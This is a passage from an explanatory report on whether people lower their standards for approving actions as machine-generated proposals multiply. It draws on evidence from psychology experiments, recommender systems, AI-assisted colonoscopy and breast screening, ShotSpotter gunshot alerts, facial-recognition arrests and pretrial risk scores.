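As a list grows, good candidates often become a smaller share of it. Psychologists studying how people judge things that become rare have found effects in opposite directions.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then started to call dots blue that they would earlier have rejected. In follow-up experiments, this happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue. People asked to pick out threatening faces also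 broadened what they counted as threatening when such faces became rarer.

In another of their experiments, which more closely resembles official approval, participants played members of an ethics board and decided which of 240 proposed studies to allow. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Adding many more weak candidates would change the mix in the other direction. A mediocre proposal would look better by comparison, and reviewers might let it through. The same would happen if reviewers were looking for sound candidates instead, because these would become rarer and the idea of "sound" would widen to include weaker cases. This is an extrapolation, because Levari and colleagues tested the effect of making something more common only with dots. The effect may also be modest, since *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found only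 small shifts in the same direction when people judged whether symptoms amounted to mental illness.

People who search images for rare objects tend to set a higher bar for saying that they see one. Jeremy Wolfe and others have shown that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which about half of the images contained a target and searches in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to say that they saw one. The average shift in c, which measures that readiness, was about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d', did not change reliably. Professionals shifted about as much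 as novices.

The true shift is probably smaller than that, though its direction is very consistent. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also obtained usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that met their criteria.

Feedback explains much of the conflict. In many search experiments, people learn after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, they nearly always learn that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing. The dot experiments gave no such feedback, and people who have answered "no" many times in a row may start to doubt their own idea of what counts as blue. In one set of categorisation experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, rarity made people stricter when they got feedback and more lenient when they did not.

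Feedback is only part of the explanation, though. In the combined search studies, people without feedback still became stricter when targets were rare, but less so than people with it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became stricter with feedback, but without it rarity had no significant effect on the bar. The lenient shift seems to appear mostly when people sort single items along a continuum, and less when they search a cluttered picture for an object.

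Reviewing proposed actions is usually more like sorting than searching, because each case arrives separately with stronger or weaker evidence, and reviewers rarely find out immediately whether they were right. Reviewers who see many weak candidates therefore seem somewhat more likely to lower their bar than to raise it, although lowering it would be wrong under the cost rule.

Some reviewers get delayed, one-sided feedback. A tax office eventually learns which of its audits found nothing, but it seldom learns which unaudited returns were fraudulent. Staff who hear only about needless audits would probably become stricter about which returns they audit. These experiments changed the mix of items but not their number, so their results apply to a longer list only if the list also gets worse.

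### Do recommendations add choices or replace them?

Recommender systems offer much larger samples. They also help with the separate problem that people who accept many suggestions might have done the same things without them.

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not show them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) randomly divided the 750 films each user was predicted to like best into three sets of similar predicted quality. The site could recommend films from only one set. It used films from the second set only in surveys, where users saw a title and poster and said how much they expected to like the film. It used the third set for neither purpose. The main analysis followed 1,006 users for up to six months.

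Users watched 1.2% of the films that the site neither included in the survey nor recommended. Seeing a film in the survey added 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation added 1.8. Reminding people that a film existed therefore had little effect, while recommending it more than doubled the chance that they would watch it.

The site's own predictions rated the recommended films no higher than the others, but people were more willing to accept them because the site had recommended them. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the rating the site predicted. They were also more likely to open the film's details page. In terms of the cost rule, a recommendation changed p, the chance they gave the film of being worth watching, so they could have accepted it without lowering their bar. An official may react to a machine's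 proposal in the same way, which is reasonable if the machine is reliable but dangerous otherwise.

Aridor and colleagues compared films, so their main result does not show whether people watched more films overall. Someone who watches a recommended film may skip another they would have found themselves.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts measured this kind of overlap on Amazon in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015). In their example, a shopper looking at winter gloves clicks on a recommended hat. In the logs, the click counts as caused by the recommendation, but a person shopping for winter clothes might have searched for a hat anyway.

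To separate the two, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed steady. If 1,000 more people visit the glove page, general interest in hats stays the same and the hat gets 30 more clicks, then the recommendation causes about 3 clicks per 100 visits. The researchers found more than 4,000 such jumps in the browsing records of 2.1 million people and estimated that recommendations did cause about 3 clicks per 100 visits. Before the jumps, people had clicked at roughly four times that rate, so at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them.

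The estimate covers only one type of recommendation on one site, and the products with sudden jumps were more popular than average. It also measures page views rather than purchases, which the researchers could not reliably see. But a 2012 experiment on a Latin American shopping site, described by Sharma and colleagues, supports the estimate. It randomly gave or denied recommendations to 600,000 users. Recommendations increased page views per user by 5% to 9%, while estimates based on simple click counts are usually 10% to 30% of a site's activity.

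An army or a tax office that counts approved machine proposals will probably overstate how much action the machine added in the same way, because its staff would have found some of those cases themselves. The error should be smaller when the machine finds cases that no one would have looked for. Neither study tested whether people's choices got worse as the number of recommendations grew, so they provide more evidence about how much people act than about whether they accept weaker suggestions.

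### Why daters may be pickier than officials

Pronk and Denissen (2020) found that online daters became more likely to reject people as they saw more profiles. The self-rated experts who tired of constant financial advice also became more likely to reject it. These results suggest that seeing more options can make people more selective and does not always lower their standards.

Search theory can explain why daters hold out for someone better when many profiles are available. It does not predict that their standards will keep rising as they go through the profiles, unless they are still discovering how many there are. Boredom or discouragement could also explain why they accept fewer people as they go. Because there is no agreed answer to whom a person should accept, a falling acceptance rate cannot show whether daters got better at screening or just said no more often.

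A rising bar is less likely with official approvals than with dating profiles, because profiles compete with each other. An evening spent with one person can't be spent with someone else. Films compete in the same way, and so do phrases that could complete the same sentence. But an official can usually approve one strike or audit without giving up the next, until the staff or the money runs out.

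The harm from a mistake also falls on different people. Someone who chooses a bad date or film wastes their own evening. When an official approves a needless audit, the taxpayer bears most of the burden, and after a wrong strike, the people who are hit suffer nearly all of the harm. The official is more likely to face the effort of checking a case and the risk of blame for overruling the machine.

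Beck and colleagues' task is closer to official review than dating is. The emissions figures did not compete with each other, and a wrong answer had little consequence for the participants. People accepted more figures when rejecting one took extra work. An office creates the same imbalance if it lets reviewers approve with one click but makes them explain each rejection. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are unsound, a reviewer who keeps to the standard has to write 900 explanations.

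## What do medical trials show when a machine flags more findings?

Medicine has large randomised trials in which a machine proposes extra candidates, a clinician decides about each one, and a laboratory later shows whether the decision was right. Most of the experiments so far lacked this combination. The best-studied case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for small growths in the bowel called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, but many others are harmless.

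Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether the box contains a polyp and, if so, whether to remove it. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope, and by that standard the removal was sound if the polyp was an adenoma but not if it was harmless.

Pathologists only see what doctors remove, so if a doctor notices a polyp and leaves it alone, nobody learns whether that was right. The trials therefore measure the yield but not the complete false-alarm rate.

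### More adenomas and more harmless polyps

Cesare Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials of AI software for colonoscopies, with 18,232 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients with the software and 35.9% without it, according to ACP Gastroenterology's *Studies show mixed results for artificial intelligence during colonoscopies* (2023). Doctors using the software also removed more harmless polyps, 0.52 per examination instead of 0.34, and took about half a minute longer to inspect the colon.

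The Hospitalist (2023) reports that most of the extra adenomas were 5 mm or smaller, and that the software did not increase the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. In a Spanish trial of 3,213 people with positive stool tests, doctors using the software found more small and flat growths, but they found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients, compared with 34.6% without it.

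Some evidence suggests that the software helps doctors find more serious growths. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, pooled 44 trials and found that doctors detected at least one advanced growth in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it, although the average number of advanced growths per examination hardly differed. In a more recent trial, *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, doctors using the software found about twice as many large adenomas, many of which were flat and easy to overlook.

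In eight non-randomised studies of ordinary practice, with 9,782 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44% of patients with the software and 38% without it, and removed 0.52 harmless polyps per examination with it and 0.47 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adenoma figures are close to those from the trials but much less certain, so they don't show that the software fails in practice. Doctors may also pay less attention to the software outside a trial.

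### Did a larger share of the removed polyps turn out to be harmless?

In Hassan's pooled analysis, doctors removed 0.34 harmless polyps per examination without the software and 0.52 with it. In the pooled analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, they found 0.78 adenomas per examination without it and 0.98 with it. Together, these figures suggest that harmless polyps rose from roughly 30% to 35% of the combined total, though this is only an estimate because the two analyses cover different sets of trials.

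Individual studies vary. *Computer-Aided Detection Improves Adenomas per Colonoscopy for Screening and Surveillance Colonoscopy* (Shaukat et al., 2022) randomised 1,440 Americans. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* was a quasi-randomised trial with about 400 patients in each group. The software looked worst in *Clinical evaluation of a real-time artificial intelligence-based polyp detection system* (Quan et al., 2022), a US pilot study. The table uses each source's counts, although the sources define a harmless polyp slightly differently.

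| Source | Harmless share without software | Harmless share with software | Harmless share of the extra polyps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two pooled analyses | 30% | 35% | 47% |
| Shaukat and colleagues | 34% | 34% | 37% |
| *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| Quan and colleagues | 33% | 42% | 59% |

The last column is the most useful for judging marginal cases. In the pooled trials, doctors removed nearly one extra harmless polyp for every extra adenoma, even though the harmless share of all polyps removed rose by only about 5 percentage points.

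Shaukat and colleagues also used a broader measure, which counts some other types of polyp as worth removing, and by that measure the share worth removing fell from 71.7% to 67.4%. They reported no decrease because the drop was within a margin they had set for the test, but such a test can rule out only a large drop, not a small one. The software's maker funded the trial. Baxi, Brugge and colleagues (2024) later analysed the same data in *Patient and procedural factors associated with true histology rates* and also found the overall share similar in the two groups.

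Most of the extra polyps found with the software are very small. If small polyps are more often harmless than large ones, the harmless share would rise even if doctors applied the same standard, so a small rise doesn't necessarily mean that doctors became less selective.

### Did doctors lower the bar or see more polyps?

Trials that examine each patient twice provide better evidence. Wang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for reducing missed detection of adenomas and polyps in colonoscopy*, pooled five such trials with 1,624 patients. An adenoma found only in the second examination counted as missed in the first. Doctors missed 15.9% of adenomas with AI software and 35.9% without it.

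Wang and colleagues also report the miss rate for all polyps. Subtracting the adenomas shows how often doctors found the other polyps, most of which were probably harmless.

| Found in the first examination | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas | 64% | 84% |
| Other polyps | 61% | 80% |
| Adenomas as a share of all polyps found | 53% | 51% |

With the first row as the hit rate and the second as the false-alarm rate, c falls from about −0.33 to −0.92, while d' stays close to zero. This large drop in c mostly reflects what the software made visible, rather than a lower bar. A doctor cannot reject a polyp without seeing it, and these rates do not distinguish polyps the doctor overlooked from those the doctor inspected and chose to leave.

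The third row supports this explanation. Doctors found about 30% more polyps in the first examination, and adenomas made up almost the same share of them. Most of the additional removals in colonoscopy therefore seem to come from finding more polyps that meet roughly the same standard for removal.

The software may still lower the bar for removing polyps somewhat. Hassan told The Hospitalist that the trials could not exclude a change in how doctors behaved, since most of them knew when the software was on. *Artificial intelligence–assisted colonoscopy for adenoma and polyp detection* (Shiha, Oka and colleagues, 2023) pooled 12 trials, only one of which used a sham system to hide whether the software was on. A doctor who would normally leave a tiny bump alone might remove it once the software draws a box around it, perhaps to avoid blame for ignoring the machine. To detect this, researchers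 would have to compare decisions about the same visible polyps with and without a box.

### More treatment under the same rules

Even a correct finding may not help the patient, because some real abnormalities would never have caused harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. A clinical expert told NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use, that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, 2026). Removing a tiny adenoma is therefore sound by the pathologist's standard but will usually do nothing to prevent cancer.

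Extra findings can also lead to more colonoscopies later. Guidelines set follow-up partly by how many polyps a doctor finds, for example whether there are five or more. If the software helps a doctor find a fifth polyp, the patient may need another examination sooner, even though the rule hasn't changed. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in a trial of 1,356 people that extra tiny adenomas in patients with positive stool tests led to more intensive follow-up schedules (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*).

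The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weighed these burdens against the possible benefits in a position statement by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. Its modelling suggested that for every 10,000 people examined with the software, 635 more would need follow-up over ten years and 11 fewer would get bowel cancer, or about 58 extra people in follow-up for each cancer avoided. The cancer estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 35 fewer cases to 17 more.

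The society's panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of the software. Another international panel used the same evidence and made a weak recommendation against routine use. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. In March 2026, NICE allowed six systems for four years while their makers collect more evidence, including on later cancers and how the software changes treatment.

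Much of this disagreement is about which costs to use in the cost rule. The two panels that made recommendations agreed that the benefits were small and uncertain, but they weighed a possible cancer avoided and years of additional examinations differently. Even if doctors applied an agreed bar perfectly, it could still be unclear whether the bar was in the right place.

### Why did older breast-screening software cause more recalls?

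Earlier software for mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, provides stronger evidence of a lowered bar. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, a study of 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced software that marked suspicious spots for radiologists to check. After those seven introduced it, biopsies rose by about 20%, and the share of women without cancer who had a false alarm rose from 9.8% to 12.8%. The share of cancers that radiologists caught also rose, from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

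Those rates give a d' of about 2.15 before the software and 2.13 after it, while c falls from 0.22 to 0.07. Radiologists became more willing to call women back, but their ability to tell who had cancer barely changed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the facilities chose whether to adopt the software. A comparison across all 43 facilities also linked the software to lower overall accuracy, so some radiologists may have become worse at distinguishing cancer from harmless tissue. As in colonoscopy, some of the extra recalls may have come from spots that radiologists would not otherwise have noticed.

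MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, had a much better result. Kristina Lång and colleagues published its first findings in 2023, covering about 80,000 women. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not. The two groups were almost the same size, so the totals are easy to compare:

| Group | Recalls | Cancers detected | Share of recalls that found cancer |
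|---|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | 817 | 203 | 25% |
| Screening with AI | 861 | 244 | 28% |

The AI group had 44 more recalls and 41 more detected cancers. The share of recalls that found cancer rose, whereas it would normally have fallen if radiologists had only lowered the bar for recall. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. These results suggest that radiologists using AI became better at finding cancer, although some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm.

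MASAI also used AI differently from the older software, which placed marks on most mammograms, nearly all of them on harmless tissue. Radiologists had to check those marks on top of their usual work. In MASAI, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score and one read the rest, whereas standard screening used two readers for every mammogram. Radiologists saw marks only on images with higher scores. They did 44% fewer readings in total, even though the system gave them additional candidate findings to review.

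Better software, fewer marks and the reallocation of readers all came at the same time, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The starting points also differed. The American facilities already had a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%, while Swedish radiologists recalled only about 2% of women.

### What happens when false alarms multiply?

Clinicians often dismiss most of a machine's alerts. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites research that counted about 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, mostly caused by the bowel wall. Only about 1.6 of them were relevant, and false alarms added 1% to the time doctors spent withdrawing the scope, so doctors seem to have dismissed more than nine in ten almost immediately. The paper also cites a study in which 80% of alarms during heart surgery led to no treatment.

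A high dismissal rate, like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, does not by itself show whether people are paying attention, since dismissing a false alarm is the right response.

Chung and colleagues tested whether more false alarms made doctors perform worse. Eight doctors at a screening centre in Seoul examined 3,047 people, some without software and some with one of two related polyp-detection systems. Both systems detected every polyp in a set of test videos, but in 50 minutes of footage one raised 164 false alarms and the other 62.

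| Result | No software | Many false alarms | Fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients with only harmless polyps removed, among those who had any removed | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |
| Harmless polyps per examination | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Doctors using the noisier system found adenomas in fewer patients than doctors using the quieter one, and more of their patients had only harmless polyps removed. That looks more like a loss of sensitivity than simply a lower bar, because if the extra alarms had only lowered the bar, doctors should have found adenomas in more patients as well as performing more needless removals.

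The share of patients who had only harmless tissue removed rose most among the doctors who were usually best at finding adenomas, from 22.6% without software to 30.1% with the noisier system. Chung and colleagues suspect that these doctors were more vigilant and so followed up more false alarms.

The study was not randomised, and the systems differed in more than the number of alarms. The one with more alarms also reacted faster, and more of its false alarms stayed on screen long enough to attract attention. The average number of harmless polyps per examination barely differed between the three groups, so the study provides little evidence that more false alarms led doctors to remove many more harmless polyps.

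## Do machine-made leads bring police stops, arrests and detention on weaker grounds?

US police must meet a legal standard before they stop or arrest someone, whereas doctors in the colonoscopy trials decided for themselves how suspicious a polyp had to look before they removed it. Officers may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts, not just a hunch, suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. To pat the person down for weapons, they also need reason to think the person is armed. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard that is met when the evidence would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Neither standard specifies a numerical probability, so officers and judges can apply it more leniently without changing its wording.

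A machine-generated lead normally meets neither standard on its own. A gunshot alert gives a place and a time but no suspect, and a face match shows only that two pictures look alike. The lead should prompt officers to look for facts about a particular person before they act.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire. Software picks out possible gunshots and locates them by comparing when, and from what direction, the sound reached each sensor. An employee of SoundThinking, the company that runs the system, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

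In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the city's Office of Inspector General analysed the 50,176 alerts that officers responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded finding evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 10.9% of the 41,830 alerts with a known outcome and 9.1% of all alerts.

In the monthly figures, alerts appear to have become less likely to be followed by evidence of a gun crime as their number grew. From January to May 2020, officers found such evidence after 985 of 10,073 alerts, or 9.8%. In the same months of 2021, they found it after 1,314 of 16,009 alerts, or 8.2%. The 5,936 extra alerts came with only 329 extra findings, or 5.5%, although gaps in the records could account for some of the difference.

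Officers went to every one of these alerts, so the bar could only be lowered after they arrived, when they used their own judgment about whom to stop. The Office of Inspector General could match 1,056 alerts to at least one stop report, and those reports covered 1,740 people. Officers patted someone down after 78% of these 1,056 alerts, made an arrest after 23% and recovered a gun after 14%. Without the same figures for stops unrelated to an alert, we cannot tell whether 14% is low.

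Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert in the records. The Office read a random sample of 72, one from each of the 12 police districts with sensors for each of six quarters. In 10 of the 72, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area, rather than any particular alert, as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. Only one of those 10 stops led to an arrest.

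In that case, officers in an area with many alerts saw a man grab his waistband and run, and he dropped a gun during the chase. In the other two reports that the Office printed in full, officers patted a man down and found no weapon. In one, an officer on patrol in an area "known for its high volume" of alerts approached a car parked too far from the kerb. The passenger had reached for his waist and leaned forward, and his hands were trembling. In the other, a man made an obscene gesture at officers and had something heavy in his hoodie pocket. The officers cited the many alerts nearby as a reason to think it might be a gun.

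These reports are unusually direct evidence that police can use the number of machine alerts in an area, apart from any single alert, as part of their justification for acting. The number is the same for everyone in a neighbourhood, so it cannot help an officer tell who is carrying a gun. When it makes the difference, the officer needs less evidence about the individual than in a neighbourhood with fewer alerts, which lowers the bar for police action against everyone who lives there. The cost rule would allow this if more people were carrying guns where alerts were frequent. The law is stricter, because the Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that being in a high-crime area is not enough for reasonable suspicion, although officers may consider it alongside other facts.

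The sample cannot show how common this reasoning was. If the sample were representative, about 190 of the 1,366 reports would contain it, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 320, but every district got equal weight regardless of how many reports it had filed. Officers may also have relied on the frequency of alerts without writing it down, or written it down to strengthen a stop they would have made anyway. There is also no comparison with the period before the sensors, when officers could already describe a place as a high-crime area. Some may have replaced that phrase with a reference to alerts.

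An alert also played a disputed part in a murder case. Chicago police accused Michael Williams, then 65, of shooting a neighbour inside his car in 2020, and he spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges for lack of evidence. ShotSpotter's contract with the city stated that the system could not reliably detect shots inside vehicles. According to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*, Chicago agreed in 2026 to pay Williams $500,000 without any finding that it was responsible. The city had earlier agreed to pay $90,000 to two men who said officers improperly stopped them because of alerts. SoundThinking (2026) disputes that the alert led to Williams's arrest, which came almost three months later, and notes that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter.

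### Do leads make stops less arbitrary?

Police and vendors argue that leads direct officers to where they are needed. A precise alert could also make stops fairer. An officer who knows that someone fired a gun on a corner three minutes ago has a better reason to stop a car speeding away than one who relies on the neighbourhood's reputation. One of the Chicago reports describes almost exactly this kind of stop, in which officers found a loaded gun under the driver's seat.

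Alerts can also reveal shootings that nobody reports. The Office of Inspector General cites a study of Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of shooting incidents prompted an emergency call. Chicago police credited ShotSpotter with detecting hundreds of unreported shootings, and the company pointed to an audit that found it 97% accurate (WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* (2021)). High accuracy is compatible with the low yield, because a shooter can leave before officers arrive and shell casings can be hard to find. In *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence*, Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general, said the office's study assessed operational value, not technological accuracy.

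Police took an average of 8 minutes 6 seconds to respond to an alert alone and 10 minutes 48 seconds to respond to an emergency call alone, according to police figures reported by Clauss in *The Rundown*. But after Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. This may be because officers no longer had to investigate dozens of alerts a day.

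It remains unclear whether the alerts made stops less arbitrary. If they did, officers with better leads would have made fewer stops on vague grounds, but Chicago's stop records were too poorly linked to its alerts to show whether this happened. The ten reports are evidence against this, because in them officers treated precise alerts as a general reputation for the area.

Predictive policing, which uses past crime data to forecast where crime is likely, raises the same problem. *Bang!*, a law review article, discusses it together with gunshot alerts. Extra patrols in an area will lead to more stops there even if the bar for a stop stays the same. A lower bar would show up in the grounds for those stops, for example if officers began to cite the forecast itself as a reason to suspect the people they met.

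### Arrests based on face matches

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with a database and returns the most similar faces. A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but also more likely to contain an innocent person who looks very much like them.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. His lawsuit accuses a detective of relying solely on a face match, although the department's policy treated matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective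 denies wrongdoing.

The judge also saw good reason to believe that no court would have granted the arrest warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A warrant should add a second reviewer, but that reviewer sees only the evidence that the police include. If the police leave out that the case rests on a face match, the reviewer cannot apply the right standard.

A January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation, summarised by the AI Incident Database, found that at least eight people in the United States had been wrongfully arrested after a face match. Some officers seemed to abandon normal standards and treat the software's suggestions as facts. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Police could probably have ruled out most of the eight people with basic checks, such as asking where they were at the time.

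The count has since risen to at least fourteen people, including Kimberlee Williams, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Williams lives in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but Maryland police obtained warrants for her arrest after a bank investigator ran security footage through facial recognition and sent them her name (INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*). In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026).

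Williams's case shows that a police rule about running searches may not cover every match, because a private company can supply the match. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, writes that a wrongful-arrest suit against police in Reno, Nevada, also raises questions about reliance on private security systems.

Sometimes the police have evidence besides a facial recognition match, but it is weak. In August 2024, officers in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a city about 300 miles from his home. The software had returned a "93 percent match", according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). That figure measures how similar two faces look, not the chance that Dillon was the culprit. The police also had a restaurant employee's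 statement that Dillon was a regular customer. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls that statement unreliable.

A witness who picks the suspect out of a set of photographs does not independently confirm the software's match, because the software chose that person for resembling the culprit. An innocent match will therefore probably look more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do. The ACLU of Minnesota says this problem contributed to three wrongful arrests by Detroit police.

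Suppose, for illustration, that a match has a 10% chance of being correct, and that a witness shown six photographs picks the culprit 70% of the time when the culprit is among them. If the witness would pick an innocent match one time in six, a positive identification raises the chance that the match is correct to about 32%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike half the time, the chance rises only to about 13%. An officer who doesn't allow for the resemblance will think the case is much stronger than it is.

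These cases show that some officers make arrests on too little evidence, but they give weaker support to the idea that officers accept less evidence as leads multiply. Each arrest followed a match to one person, and officers who described a "100% match" seem to have believed that their evidence was strong, which is closer to automation bias. The counts also omit the number of searches and correct arrests, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. They do not show whether detectives who use the software arrest the wrong person more often than detectives who rely on witnesses alone.

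Detroit police now rarely use facial recognition software. They ran nine searches in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Detroit's rules allow searches only for violent crimes and home invasions and forbid arrests based only on a match.

### Do risk scores change whom judges detain?

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many US courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The evidence on detention is better than the evidence on stops and arrests, because some courts changed what judges saw while leaving the rest of the process much the same.

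In Kentucky, a court employee described each case to a judge by phone and often said whether the person's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release people with low or moderate risk without requiring bail money. The method for calculating risk stayed the same. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared decisions in about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Albright used high-risk cases, which never got a recommendation, to estimate what would have happened without one. For people just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40%. The estimate accounts for the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously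 ignored in about a fifth of cases.

Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from these people's low scores, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. This fits the theory that judges find a decision safer when they can share the blame for it.

The Kentucky recommendation made judges more lenient, so it raised the bar for action if the action is demanding money bail. It did so on a large scale because the state set the cutoff where about 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. With a different cutoff, the same scores could have led to a lenient recommendation for far fewer people.

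Removing a lenient recommendation may make release less likely. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, which found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

The Kentucky law had a much smaller effect on how many defendants left jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Part of the difference from Albright's result is probably that many people could already get out by paying, so dropping the payment changed the terms of their release but not whether they were released.

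A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found little effect even on the bail decision. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to produce three risk scores. Court staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation if the case number was even, and withheld them if it was odd. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Their counts give these shares of people who had to pay cash bail:

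| People arrested | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |

The overall difference is negligible. Imai and colleagues found suggestive signs that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but each group had only about 200 women, so the difference for women could easily be due to chance. They also concluded that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is very harmful, so a judge who followed them more closely might have imposed cash bail on people who did not need it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, explains that cash bail does not always mean jail, since people who can pay may go home.

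The two courts started from different positions, which may explain why their results differ. Kentucky's recommendation contradicted what judges had been doing in most cases, while the Dane County judge already released about three-quarters of people without cash bail. The models by Raji and Liu also imply that the judge might have responded differently if every case, instead of half, had come with the assessment.

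A second trial, in four Utah counties, could also test whether risk scores affect findings of probable cause (*Triage Score*, 2026). Utah judges worked from written files and decided at the same time whether to release the person and whether the police had probable cause for the arrest. Some files included the risk score, which has no bearing on whether the person committed the alleged crime. The researchers could see everything the judge saw, so they could check whether judges accepted weaker police evidence when it came with a high score.

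## What happens when a machine draws up the list of people to audit, investigate or cut off?

Tax offices, benefit agencies and child-protection services receive far more returns, claims and phone calls than their staff can check, so they have to choose whom to look at. Police officers and judges, by contrast, usually decide about someone who has already come to their attention. Typically, software scores every case, managers choose a cut-off, and the cases above it go on a list. An official then opens each case on the list, gathers evidence and decides whether the person owes money or needs a visit.

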